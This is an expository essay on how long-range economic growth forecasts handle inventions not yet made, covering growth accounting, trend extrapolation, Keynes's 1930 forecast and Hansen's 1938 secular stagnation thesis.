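# How long-range growth forecasts have handled technologies not yet invented

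## What a long-range growth forecast assumes about inventions

A long-range growth forecast is a prediction of how much an economy will produce, in total or per person, ten or more years ahead. Governments use such forecasts to plan pensions, public debt and power stations, and economists have published them for about a century. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Booms and recessions mostly determine output over a year or two, but their effects largely cancel out over several decades. Long-run output depends mainly on how much better people get at producing things, which depends heavily on inventions. Some of those inventions don't exist when the forecast is made, but the forecaster still has to assume something about them, even if only by leaving them out.

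Small differences in the assumed growth rate lead to large differences in the forecast because growth compounds. Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives the approximate number of years an economy takes to double, which is 50 at 1.4 per cent a year and 33 at 2.1 per cent. After a century, the slower economy is about 4 times its original size and the faster one about 8 times. *Longer-Run Trends and the U.S. Economy* (2023), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compares twenty years of growth at 2.25 per cent with twenty years at 1.75 per cent. The faster path leaves Americans about $10,000 a head better off at the end, or about 13 per cent of what they earned on average in 2023.

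### Growth accounting

Economists split growth into its sources with a piece of arithmetic called growth accounting, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow. Suppose that output depends on capital (machines, buildings, software), on labour, and on a multiplier for how much a given bundle of the two yields. The standard way to write this is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, A the multiplier and α a number between 0 and 1. Turn each quantity into its growth rate and the multiplication becomes, to a close approximation, a sum:

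growth of output = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the multiplier A. Capital's share, α, is the fraction of all income that goes to the owners of capital, and labour's share is the rest. The shares serve as weights because, in a competitive market, an input's earnings reflect how much a little more of it would add to output.

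The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this calculation every year. Its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6 per cent in 2025, while capital grew 2.7 per cent and labour 1.1 per cent. The Bureau puts the combined growth of capital and labour at 1.7 per cent, which implies a capital share of about 0.38. So capital contributed 0.38 × 2.7, or 1.0 percentage point, and labour 0.62 × 1.1, or 0.7 of a point. Subtracting 1.7 from 2.6 leaves TFP growth of 0.9 per cent; the Bureau, working from unrounded numbers, gets 0.8 per cent.

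Nobody observed that 0.8 directly. Economists measure technology "through the back door", in the phrase of Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a teaching text: they subtract every cause they can count and credit progress with the remainder. The remainder contains a good deal besides inventions. BLS lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses alongside technological change. Solow admitted as much. He used "technical change", as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts, as shorthand for "any kind of shift in the production function", and his fellow economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance". (It also leaves out some of what inventions do for people, since GDP measures many new goods badly.)

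Nobody in 2026 can say what engineers will invent in 2045, or how it will affect hospitals or freight, but a forecaster can assume a single rate of total factor productivity (TFP) growth for that year to cover whatever they invent. Official forecasters work this way. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, estimates how much the economy can produce mainly from the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock and potential TFP (CBO 2023). Unnamed inventions are covered mostly by potential TFP. Occasionally a forecast also accounts for a specific technology. In 2026, CBO projected faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI.

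Inventions also induce investment. A firm that wants to use a new kind of machine has to buy it, and the Bureau's method counts the purchase as capital. Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015) uses a version of the accounting that credits such induced investment to TFP. On its figures, US output per hour grew 2.5 per cent a year between 1948 and 2013, and TFP supplied 2.0 points of that, or 80 per cent. On the Bureau's figures, TFP supplied 0.9 of 2.0 points between 1987 and 2025. The periods differ, but so does the accounting, and a reader who compares two forecasts of "TFP growth" needs to know which measure each forecaster means.

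TFP is the source of growth that forecasters understand least, and it has also done the most to make growth fast or slow. In Jones's table, output per hour grew 3.3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.6 per cent from 1973 to 1990, while TFP's contribution fell from 3.2 percentage points to 0.8. The drop in TFP growth accounts for the whole slowdown, and Jones writes that economists have never convincingly identified the slowdown's causes.

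### Three meanings of "no new technology"

Forecasters often describe a baseline as containing no new transformative technology. That description can refer to at least three different assumptions, which lead to very different growth forecasts.

One assumption is that technology stays frozen, so firms go on using today's methods and TFP growth is zero. Output per person can still grow for a while, since firms can buy more of the existing machines and people can stay longer at school, but a farmer's second tractor helps less than the first, and growth eventually stops. Hardly anyone offers this as a forecast, but it is useful for seeing how much growth depends on new methods. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate the effect of a milder freeze. They divide production into tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and ask what would have happened if the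 set of tasks done by machines had stayed as it was in 1950, while the machines, the workers and everything else went on improving at their historical rates. In their preliminary estimate, this removes 87 per cent of the TFP growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023, where a complete freeze would by definition remove all of it. The exact figure deserves some caution because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to establish which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they call "heroic".

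A forecaster may instead make a forecast from known technologies, which estimates what each invention already in view will add to output and sums the results. Each invention gives a one-time gain, which is complete once the invention has spread everywhere. If everything in view would eventually raise output by 10 per cent, and this takes twenty years, it adds a little under half a percentage point to annual growth for twenty years and nothing afterwards. The further ahead the forecaster looks, the closer the forecast comes to the frozen case, because the listed inventions stop adding to growth. A list drawn up in 1870 could have included railways, steam engines and the telegraph, but not the transistor.

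The most common assumption is that growth will continue at its past average rate. In this method, called trend extrapolation, the forecaster takes the growth rate of the last fifty or hundred years and carries it forward without saying which inventions will sustain it. This is much less cautious than it looks, because inventions that were once unknown produced the past average. Someone who projected American growth at 2 per cent a year from 1870 was in effect predicting inventions worth as much as electrification, the car, antibiotics and the computer, without knowing about any of them. Someone who projects 2 per cent from 2026 is making the same kind of prediction about the inventions of the next hundred years.

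A forecast that extends the 2 per cent trend assumes that inventions on the scale of electricity will keep arriving, so it will be too high if none do. Even a very important new technology will raise growth above the trend only if it contributes more than the inventions the trend already includes. People who disagree about a particular technology may be disagreeing about this background stream of inventions. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether advanced AI will transform society stem more from rival views of how technological change proceeds than from views about AI itself.

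### The American trend

Forecasters take trend extrapolation seriously because it has worked well for the United States. Output per person there has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1870, rising from around $3,000 to more than $50,000 by 2014 in constant prices. On a logarithmic scale, the record is very nearly a straight line. An economist in 1929 who fitted a line to the figures from 1880 onwards and extended it would have predicted output per person in 1987 with an error of about 5 per cent. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, over a period that included the Depression, a world war and the arrival of the computer.

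Jones's 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* lists major inventions from electric light, which was still experimental in the 1870s, through the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and personal computers to the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the passage. None of these inventions appears to have changed the long-run growth rate. Computing is the most striking case, since a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. A forecaster who had known that in 1970 might well have predicted an unrecognisable economy, but income per person went on growing at about 2 per cent a year.

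Several of these are general-purpose technologies, a term from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, whose examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Such a technology spreads into many industries, has a lot of room for improvement, and makes research in the industries that use it more productive, which leads to further inventions. The electric motor, for example, replaced the steam engine in factories and also let engineers design new tools and new factories around it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI appears to meet all three criteria, though they find only small effects on overall productivity so far.

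Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, suggests that growth may have held at 2 per cent only because a new major technology, such as electricity, arrived every few decades and prevented a slowdown. This would explain why no single invention visibly changed the growth trend, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe how America would have grown without electricity. There is also evidence that the best-known inventions get too much of the credit. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* re-estimates American TFP for 1899 to 1941 and finds that growth came from many diverse innovations across the economy, rejecting the claim that one dominant technology was behind it. If that is right, even a forecaster who had foreseen electricity in detail would have missed much of what drove growth.

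Growth has also been less steady than a long-run chart suggests. By Jones's figures, income per person grew by an average of 1.76 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 per cent from 1929 to 2007. The change is barely visible on a chart covering 150 years, but over a century the slower rate would multiply income by 5.7 and the faster by 9.1. TFP growth varied even more. *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* describes standard estimates in which it starts slow in the late nineteenth century, peaks between 1928 and 1950, and falls back after 1972 to roughly its initial pace. Income per person grew more steadily than the technical progress that supposedly drove it, so other factors must have made up the difference.

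Some sources of past growth can't continue for ever. Jones divides the 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s into three parts: 0.5 points from rising education, 0.2 from a growing share of people in work, and 1.3 from TFP. Of that 1.3, he attributes 0.7 to the rising share of effort going into research, 0.3 to a better match of people to jobs, and 0.3 to population growth. In his theory only population growth is a lasting source, because more people means more people looking for ideas. Research has also needed more people to keep up the same pace. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the 1970s. If only the contribution from population growth remained, income would grow by 0.3 per cent a year and rise by about a third in a century, against a sevenfold rise at 2 per cent. Jones doesn't predict this, and he lists forces that push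 the other way, including the millions of new researchers in China and India, and artificial intelligence. Growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, and the steady trend has lasted only 150 years, so it is good evidence about the next twenty years but rather weaker evidence about the next hundred.

### Projections, forecasts and how to grade them

A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. "If TFP grows at 1 per cent, output will double by such a year" can be correct arithmetic even if TFP then grows at half that rate. The distinction protects projectors from blame, sometimes more than it should, because readers take the central projection for a prediction and plan around it, and projectors rarely object until it fails. Stanley Engerman (2005), in *On the Accuracy of Some Past and Present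 Forecasts*, adds that most forecasts compare the present with a later equilibrium, assuming no further shocks, and give little indication of how long the transition will take. His best example is Thomas Malthus, who in 1803 expected food shortages to slow Britain's population growth within three or four decades and left the estimate unchanged in 1817. After the 1821 census, Malthus put the date a full century away without changing his theory.

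Inventions are hard to forecast because many of them are unknown unknowns, possibilities the forecaster has not thought of and so cannot assign a probability. Cheap fusion power is uncertain, but a forecaster can name it and estimate its odds. No one could have done that for the transistor in 1870, because no one had thought of it. Trend extrapolation avoids the need to list inventions by assuming that unforeseen ones will keep appearing at the same rate as in the past, so it can fail if that rate changes.

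Forecasters who state probabilities can be graded on calibration, the match between the probabilities they give and how often the events occur. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which it gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. The equivalent test for forecasts stated as ranges is coverage, which measures whether ranges meant to contain the truth nine times in ten do so. Weather forecasts can be checked every day, but a hundred-year growth forecast produces only one result, long after the forecaster has died, and most of the older forecasts gave no probabilities. One success is weak evidence of skill, since with enough forecasters somebody is bound to be right. Engerman observes that after a big move in the stock market the *New York Times* usually interviews the guru who predicted it, and that the same guru very seldom appears twice.

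## Keynes in 1930: a century of growth from two trends

One of the best-known long-range growth forecasts appears in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. He gave it as a talk several times from early 1928, mostly to student societies, and revised it for publication as the Great Depression set in. The essay is about a dozen pages long and is mainly about how people would live once they were rich. Keynes used two growth rates to estimate how rich they would be in 2030. Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008) collects sixteen economists' assessments of his forecast.

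### Two rates and a range

Britain had spent the 1920s in a slump of its own, and many people thought that the fast growth of the nineteenth century was over. Keynes thought the trouble was temporary. In his account industry had learned to save labour faster than the economy could find new work for the people it no longer needed, which he called "technological unemployment", and the banking system had kept interest rates too high. He put the waste at no more than 7.5 per cent of national income, and remarked that the rest still equalled what Britain could have produced five or six years earlier. (He doesn't say so, but this implies that he thought potential income was growing by about 1.4 per cent a year.)

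He then looked back four thousand years and wrote that, until about 1700, the ordinary person's standard of living in the best periods was at most twice that in the worst, because people made few important inventions and accumulated little capital. Invention and capital accumulation both increased from the sixteenth century. To illustrate compound interest, he calculated that the £40,000 Queen Elizabeth invested from Francis Drake's plunder, growing at 3.25 per cent a year from 1580, would have become the £4 billion that Britain held abroad in 1930. (The correct figure is about £2.9 billion, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) Coal, steam, electricity and mass production came later, and living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold.

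Keynes supposed that capital would grow by 2 per cent a year for the next hundred years, which would multiply it about sevenfold. He thought it "safe to say" that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. This was cautious, because he had just noted that output per head in American factories rose by 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, or nearly 6 per cent a year. He did not project that rate forward. He concluded that the standard of life in "progressive countries", by which he meant roughly Europe and North America, would be between four and eight times as high in a century. That implies growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

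Keynes named no new inventions. The closest he came was to suggest that farming would soon make gains like those of industry, and that within his own lifetime people might do all their farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the labour they then used. He wrote that nothing in the forecast was surprising "even in the light of our present knowledge".

Keynes also claimed that humanity could solve its "economic problem" of scarcity within the century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. He did not attach these conditions directly to his growth forecast, but he listed population and war among the things that would decide how fast incomes rose.

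Keynes never showed how the two rates produce the range. Solow, the founder of growth accounting, supplies the calculation. He reads "technical efficiency" as total factor productivity and assumes a constant population. Output per person then grows by about 1.7 per cent a year, of which 1 point comes from technology and about 0.7 from capital (2 per cent capital growth times a capital share of about 0.35). Over a century, that growth multiplies output per person by 5.4.

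Solow also objects that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would outrun output growing at 1.7 per cent, so people would have to invest an ever larger share of their income while each additional machine added less. In the long run capital can grow only as fast as output. With the same capital share, that lowers growth to about 1.5 per cent a year, or 4.6 times in a century, which is still within Keynes's range. Capital could grow at 2 per cent indefinitely if technical progress were 1.3 per cent a year, which is consistent with "more than 1 per cent".

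### The score so far

American output per person in 2022 was 7.3 times its 1930 level, according to Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*, which uses the official national accounts. That is growth of 2.2 per cent a year over 92 years, just above the top of Keynes's range and about 0.4 of a point above its middle. If growth from 2022 to 2030 exceeds about 1.2 per cent a year, output per person will be more than eight times its 1930 level. Starting in 1930 raises the growth rate a little, because the slump had already begun. Benjamin Friedman starts from 1929 instead and finds that income per person rose from $8,300 to $44,300 by 2006, both in 2006 dollars. This is also 2.2 per cent a year, though his figures end before the 2008 financial crisis.

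The evidence for Britain is rougher. Writing in about 2006, Michele Boldrin and David Levine put British income per head at more than three times its 1930s level. That implies growth of about 1.5 per cent a year or somewhat more, at most 0.3 percentage points below the middle of the range. At that rate, income would reach slightly more than four times its starting level by 2030. The true British figure may well be higher, since Boldrin and Levine put the American multiple at only four, whereas Friedman's numbers for the same date give 5.3.

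Fabrizio Zilibotti extends the test to as many as 127 countries between 1950 and 2000. Weighted by population, their growth averaged 2.9 per cent a year, which raised living standards fourfold in fifty years. Keynes had allowed a hundred years for a rise of that size. Growth of 2.9 per cent a year would raise living standards 17-fold in a century. Zilibotti concludes that humanity on average did much better than even Keynes expected.

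Zilibotti reports that world output per head grew by 2.2 per cent a year, which he calls a close match to Keynes, but two features of this test make the result look stronger than it is. Weighting by population gives great influence to China and India, which were poor and grew fast. The period also leaves out the Depression and the war, and begins with two decades in which the rich countries grew by more than 4 per cent a year. The average also includes places that stayed far poorer, such as sub-Saharan Africa, where income per head in 2000 was about 6 per cent of the rich countries' level. Keynes said little about such places, and Solow complains that Keynes's "mankind" seems to leave out Africans, Asians and Latin Americans.

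### Why it worked without the inventions

Friedman lists air conditioners, television sets, home computers and washing machines among the things that separate a modern household from one of 1930. Keynes foresaw none of them, and he didn't need to, because he was extrapolating a trend and his 1 per cent for technical efficiency included the effect of new inventions, whatever they were. He did split the trend into capital and technology, which gave him a reason to expect it to last.

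Ohanian (2008), in *Back to the Future with Keynes*, argues that Keynes's reasoning was decades ahead of its time. He finds Keynes's implicit framework "remarkably close to modern growth models", in which technical progress drives the economy along a stable long-run path. Nobody had written such a model in 1930, and the Harrod-Domar model, which dominated the subject until Solow's work of 1956, implied that market economies were unstable. Recent experience was also discouraging, since British output per person was more than 20 per cent below its pre-war trend.

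Neither of Keynes's conditions held. The Second World War began nine years after he published, the British population grew by 45 per cent, and the American population more than doubled. War did less lasting damage than he feared because technical knowledge survived it, and in the standard models an economy that loses capital grows unusually fast until it returns to its old path. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, judges that the war set Britain back but in many ways helped the United States.

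Keynes gave population growth too little weight. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, roughly the American rate, and capital by his 2 per cent, capital per person grows by only 1 per cent. Growth per person then drops to 1.35 per cent a year, which gives less than a fourfold rise in a century. Americans did far better than that. Keynes's total was therefore about right only because technology improved faster than his 1 per cent or capital grew faster than his 2 per cent, and quite possibly both.

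Keynes was also lucky about the slump, which passed as he expected even though he had misdiagnosed its cause. Boldrin and Levine point out that British productivity was growing slowly in the years before 1930, so the unemployment can't have come from a burst of labour-saving invention, as Keynes thought. Ohanian blames government policies, including generous unemployment benefits, and argues that growth resumed partly because governments later abandoned the worst of them. He thinks Britain and the United States might be much poorer today than Keynes predicted if their governments had kept those policies. Axel Leijonhufvud instead dates Britain's serious recession from its return to the gold standard in 1925. On either account recovery depended on political decisions, and a forecast made from two growth rates assumes that those decisions will turn out well.

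### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes expected people to use their new wealth to work much less. He argued that the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have could soon be satisfied, and that most people would then prefer free time to more goods. He suggested that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would be enough for anyone who still felt the urge to work. Bibow doubts that Keynes meant this as the norm for 2030, since he was writing about "many ages to come". Most readers have taken it as a forecast, which would make it badly wrong.

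According to Zilibotti, the average worker in 2000 worked 38 hours a week in the United States, 33 in Britain and between 30 and 32 in continental Europe. Longer retirement narrows the gap between these hours and Keynes's forecast, so Zilibotti also compares whole lifetimes. On Keynes's assumptions, work would take up 7.6 per cent of a person's waking hours from the age of fifteen. Zilibotti puts the real share at 14.4 per cent for someone on a 30-hour week and 18.3 per cent for someone on a 38-hour week.

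Technology did advance enough to make a short week possible. In 2022, an American could have earned the average income of 1930 in about a seventh of the time it took to earn the average income of 2022. Whether people choose to work less depends on two effects of higher pay. It makes them richer, so they can afford more free time (the income effect), but it also raises what they give up with every hour off (the substitution effect). In theory, either effect could be stronger. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours have fallen by a little under half a per cent a year over the long run, and attribute this to an income effect only slightly larger than the substitution effect. Over a century, that rate reduces hours by nearly 40 per cent, while Keynes's forecast implied a fall of about two-thirds.

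Ohanian uses a simulation to isolate Keynes's error. In a standard growth model, he has technology improve by 1.75 per cent a year, the middle of Keynes's range, and assumes that people approach a level of consumption beyond which they want no more. He sets this level so that the model reproduces the decline in American hours between 1889 and 1929. The model then predicts that hours will fall by 54 per cent between 1929 and 2029, not far from Keynes's two-thirds. Keynes's short week therefore follows from his rate of progress if people reach a point where they want no more, and this is the assumption that failed. Hours have also diverged between countries with access to much the same technology. In the mid-1970s the British, French and Germans worked 5 to 10 per cent more than Americans, but by the turn of the century they worked about 25 to 30 per cent less. Economists still dispute how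 much of the difference comes from taxes and how much from taste.

The missing inventions matter here because they gave people new things to want. According to Leijonhufvud's figures, food fell from 25.7 per cent of American household spending in 1930 to 13.7 per cent in 2000, as Keynes's reasoning would suggest, but medical care rose from 3.4 to 15.2 per cent. Much of that money bought treatments that did not exist in 1930. A forecaster can project total output without knowing what it will consist of, but it is much harder to predict when people will have enough of goods that nobody has invented.

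The fall in working hours that Keynes forecast would also slow the growth he forecast. A fall of two-thirds over a century is about 1.1 per cent a year, which, with labour's share at 0.65, takes 0.7 of a percentage point off annual growth. Solow's 1.7 per cent becomes 1.0, and output per person rises only 2.7 times. If people had taken the leisure Keynes predicted, output would have missed the bottom of his range at his rates of progress.

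### How much one success proves

Keynes's range of four- to eightfold growth over a century spans only 0.7 of a percentage point of annual growth. The American growth rate up to 1929, just under 1.8 per cent a year, falls almost exactly in the middle of that range, and the British trend that Ohanian uses, 1.4 per cent, is at its lower end. Extending either record in 1930 would have produced a forecast about as accurate as Keynes's. His contribution was the judgement that a depression was no reason to abandon the trend. This was not obvious, since in 1938 the American economist Alvin Hansen drew the opposite conclusion from the same depression.

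The forecast's success is also a single result, and Keynes considered only countries that were already growing. Japan, which he did not discuss, had reached almost eight times its 1930s income by about 2006, according to Boldrin and Levine, and much of Africa had made little progress. People also remember the essay partly because its growth forecast came true.

It is also unclear how firmly Keynes held the number. Solow calls the essay a *jeu d'esprit*, written to amuse clever schoolboys, while Leijonhufvud points out that Keynes gave it to five audiences and printed it twice. In a 1937 passage that Bibow quotes, Keynes wrote that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about several matters, including the price of copper twenty years ahead, the social position of wealth owners in 1970, and the obsolescence of a new invention.

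## Alvin Hansen in 1938: no new industries in sight

In December 1938 the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen gave the presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1939 as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*. A recovery from the Depression had begun in 1933 and collapsed in 1937. At the start of 1939, according to the Cato Institute, about 12 per cent of the American labour force was unemployed and another 5 per cent was on work relief. Keynes had treated the slump of 1930 as an interruption, but Hansen suspected that slumps had become the normal condition of a mature economy. He called this secular stagnation ("secular" here means lasting for decades). Its symptoms were "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and unemployment that never fully disappeared.

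### Why investment would run short

Households and firms save part of what they earn. If investment is less than that saving, spending falls short of what the economy can produce and employers lay people off. Hansen doubted that low interest rates could close this gap, because firms borrow only when they see a profitable use for the money. In the nineteenth century, firms had found such uses in new territory, a growing population and new inventions.

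Hansen considered new territory exhausted. Settlers had filled the American West, and he expected foreign investment to play a far smaller part over the next fifty years than it had in the nineteenth century. Population growth was also slowing. The country had added 16 million people in the 1920s and was adding half as many in the 1930s, and he cited forecasts that the 1940s would add only a third of the 1920s figure. New people need houses, water mains and power lines, and house-building alone had made up a quarter of American net investment between 1923 and 1929.

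Hansen roughly estimated that population growth accounted for about 60 per cent of investment in the United States in the late nineteenth century, and about 40 per cent in western Europe. He reasoned that American output had grown by nearly 4 per cent a year up to the First World War, that more than half of that growth came from a larger workforce, and that capital had grown about as fast as output. Without population growth and new territory, he thought, the economy might lose half or more of its usual outlets for investment.

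That left inventions, and Hansen thought only large new industries would be enough. An industry needs a lot of new capital while it grows and much less once it stops. Suppose it uses $3 of equipment for every $1 of annual sales. While sales rise by $10 million a year, it buys $30 million of additional equipment annually. When sales level off, however high they are, it buys only replacements. The economy therefore needs new giant industries to take over as the old ones mature. Railways had done this in the nineteenth century, and the car, with the roads it required, had done it more recently. In the 1930s, Hansen said, "nothing has emerged". He also thought that large firms facing little price competition were slowing progress by shelving patents and keeping old machines until they had paid for themselves.

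### A forecast from known technologies

Hansen saw "no basis" for believing that new industries were a thing of the past, but also none for assuming that one requiring as much investment as the railway or the car would soon appear. New industries had always arrived in leaps, so the next one might be a long time coming. This is a reasonable warning against trend extrapolation, since a steady average can hide long gaps.

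But when Hansen had to say what would probably happen, he relied on the industries he could see. The railway had stopped growing, the car was maturing, and he could name no successor. Leaving out an industry because nobody can name it leads to the same conclusion as assuming it won't come. The last step of his argument was therefore a forecast from known technologies, although he never listed them.

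Hansen said that full employment would require faster technical progress than in the past, since technology had to make up for slower population growth and the end of territorial expansion. His pessimism thus depended as much on the forecast of births as on the absence of new industries.

Hansen gave no growth rate for the future. The closest figure in the address is his estimate that output per person had been rising by about 1.5 per cent a year. He thought that a country with a stationary population could keep this up with only half the old volume of investment, though not with full employment. At that rate, total output would also grow by 1.5 per cent a year if the population stopped growing, so the figure can serve as a rough stand-in for his forecast.

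### The depression that did not return

Spending on the Second World War ended mass unemployment, but as victory approached, economists expected it to return. According to *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II* (Fogel 2005), the end of the war released about 21 million soldiers and defence workers into a job market of about 60 million people. Economists at the federal Bureau of the Budget predicted 8 to 12 million unemployed unless the government ran huge deficits, and an economist for the American Federation of Labor predicted 20 million. Paul Samuelson, a former student of Hansen's, warned that a hasty demobilisation would bring "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" that any economy had faced.

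An eight-month recession in 1945 was followed by a 37-month expansion. An eleven-month recession and a 45-month expansion came next, and by 1953 unemployment was below 3 per cent. Fogel, who judges the forecasts made at the end of the war "uniformly too pessimistic", puts American output in 1999 at 5.07 times its 1950 level. This is growth of 3.4 per cent a year, 1.9 points above the stand-in figure. Much of the gap comes from population growth. Income per person grew by about 2.2 per cent a year from 1929 to 2007, on Jones's figures, which is 0.7 of a point above Hansen's 1.5.

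Hansen was less gloomy about the immediate post-war years than many of his followers. In a 1943 essay quoted by Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016) in *Secular stagnation*, he saw the possibility of "a genuine and fairly prolonged postwar boom". His remaining doubts were about what would happen after that.

### Births, budgets and inventions

We can't tell from the postwar boom alone how wrong Hansen was about technology, because he was also wrong about births, and the government became much larger than he had thought practicable. The forecasts he cited implied that the population would grow by about 5 million in the 1940s, but it grew by about 19 million. The baby boom began less than a decade after his address and restored the population growth that he had considered the largest outlet for American investment. By his own theory, that alone might have prevented stagnation, even without a great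 new industry.

Public spending is harder to separate from technology, because the government also sped up inventions. Alexander Fleming described penicillin in 1929, but manufacturers supplied it in large amounts only during the war. Allen (1952), in *The Big Change*, judges that the atomic bomb project did in less than five years work that might otherwise have taken a generation. In the 1950s Hansen suggested that strong demand had probably stimulated technical progress, so a forecaster could not treat the pace of invention as independent of the government's budget.

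### What was visible in the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *A Great Leap Forward* that the 1930s were a decade of rapid technical progress. According to Conversable Economist's summary of his evidence, about as many Americans were working in 1941 as in 1929, with apparently the same value of capital, but they produced at least a third more. The whole increase therefore counts as TFP growth, which averaged 2.4 per cent a year, about three times the rate that BLS reports for 2025. The country was already rearming by 1941, so the two years aren't fully comparable. Field also points to rising spending on research, better roads and railways, and many advances in chemicals, electricity generation, cars and aircraft.

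This is strong evidence against the idea that progress had stopped, which is how people often remember Hansen's thesis, but weaker evidence against what he actually said. He complained that new inventions were not absorbing capital, and he worried that some of them reduced the need for it. If output rose by a third while the capital stock stayed the same, he was right that inventions were not absorbing capital. His associate Alan Sweezy wrote in 1943 that the 1930s had combined stagnation with rapid technical progress. Hansen could have known about the progress in particular industries, but Robert Gordon, who has made a similar argument about American growth today, points out that the stagnationists wrote before economists had a measure of it for the whole economy.

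Hansen could also have consulted a list of coming inventions. About eighteen months before his address, the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a survey directed by the sociologist William Ogburn. Time's *Whither Technology?* put its length at 450,000 words. The Committee called it the first major attempt to show which inventions might affect American life over the next 10 to 25 years, and *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of Ogburn's work, treats it as the first exercise in technological forecasting. The survey's horizon ran from 1947 to 1962, when stagnation did not appear. Hansen mentioned the Committee's population study in his address but not its survey of inventions.

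The newspaper article *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions* lists the 13 inventions that the Committee wanted planners to study at once. Television, air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker grew into large industries or transformed existing ones within about the stated period. So did artificial fibres, although the Committee expected these to come from cellulose, and nylon and its successors did not. Fax machines became common only in the 1980s. The photoelectric cell was put to many modest uses. Car trailers, prefabricated houses, petrol made from coal, aircraft capable of steep flight, and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in trays without soil) never became large parts of the American economy.

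The Committee shrewdly asked whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus workers to northern and western cities, and suggested that air conditioning might draw factories to warmer regions. Both happened. It considered the electron tube the greatest invention of the century, a good choice, since the tube went into television, radar and the first electronic computers. But it thought the tube's "most brilliant form" was the photoelectric cell, and it came closest to anticipating the computer when it listed mathematical calculation among the cell's possible uses.

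Penicillin, radar, nuclear energy and the computer are all missing from the 13. Most of them grew out of earlier work that a very well-informed person might have found. Mills argues in *The New Atlantis* that the bomb, radar and the computer rested on theoretical and technical work done years or decades before the war. But nobody could have listed nuclear fission in 1937, because scientists announced its discovery only in January 1939, days after Hansen spoke.

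Ogburn's team had reason to think that lists could work over this horizon. They studied 19 inventions that had come into use between 1888 and 1913. These took an average of 24 years to go from the first working model or patent to the first practical use, another 14 to succeed commercially, and 12 more to become important, or 50 years in all. If that pattern held, most of what would matter by 1960 already existed somewhere in 1937, but forecasters still had to pick out which inventions those were. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did no better than non-experts, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

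A better reading of the survey would therefore have given Hansen several candidates for the next great industry, but not the amount of capital any of them would absorb, which his argument depended on. The survey was a reason for him to be less sure of his forecast, but it didn't provide a different one.

### Did the post-war boom refute him?

The historians of economics Backhouse and Boianovsky argue that the post-war boom did not disprove Hansen's thesis. On their account, Hansen claimed that private investment would not be enough to keep a mature economy at full employment. The post-war American government was far larger than that of the 1930s and spent heavily on the Korean War and the Cold War. If its spending kept demand high, the boom is consistent with the thesis. Hansen gave the same defence in the 1950s, calling the period a "laboratory experiment" in what private firms could do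 when demand was adequate. Backhouse and Boianovsky add that the thesis went out of fashion partly for other reasons, including its awkward implication that public debt might have to keep rising and a change in economic theory that made a permanent shortage of demand hard to justify.

This defence is logically fair, since nobody has observed post-war America with a small government. It treats Hansen's thesis as a projection that unemployment would follow if the government stayed small, which it did not. But the defence applies only to his conclusion about unemployment. His expectations about births and new industries did not depend on the size of the government, and both were wrong.

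The defence also fits Hansen's later writing better than his address. In 1938 he estimated that full employment required a national income of about $80 billion. He wanted the government to spend heavily if income fell towards $60 billion, but to taper its spending as income approached $70 billion, because he feared that costs and prices would rise. He therefore doubted that a democracy could spend its way to full employment, and a long boom supported by public spending would also have surprised him at the time.

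The years just after the war partly tested Hansen's thesis. He had estimated that keeping everyone in work would cost the government some $18 billion a year, and others thought it would take annual deficits of $10 to $25 billion. Federal outlays fell by 40 per cent between the fiscal years 1945 and 1946, from $92.7 billion to $55.2 billion. The budget was in surplus by 1947, and the surplus reached nearly $12 billion in 1948. Yet unemployment in 1946 was within the 2 to 3 million that Hansen had defined as full employment. His defenders can reply that he had foreseen a temporary boom, and that even the reduced budgets were enormous by the standards of the 1930s. These points weaken the test, but the estimates that he and his allies had made were still far off.

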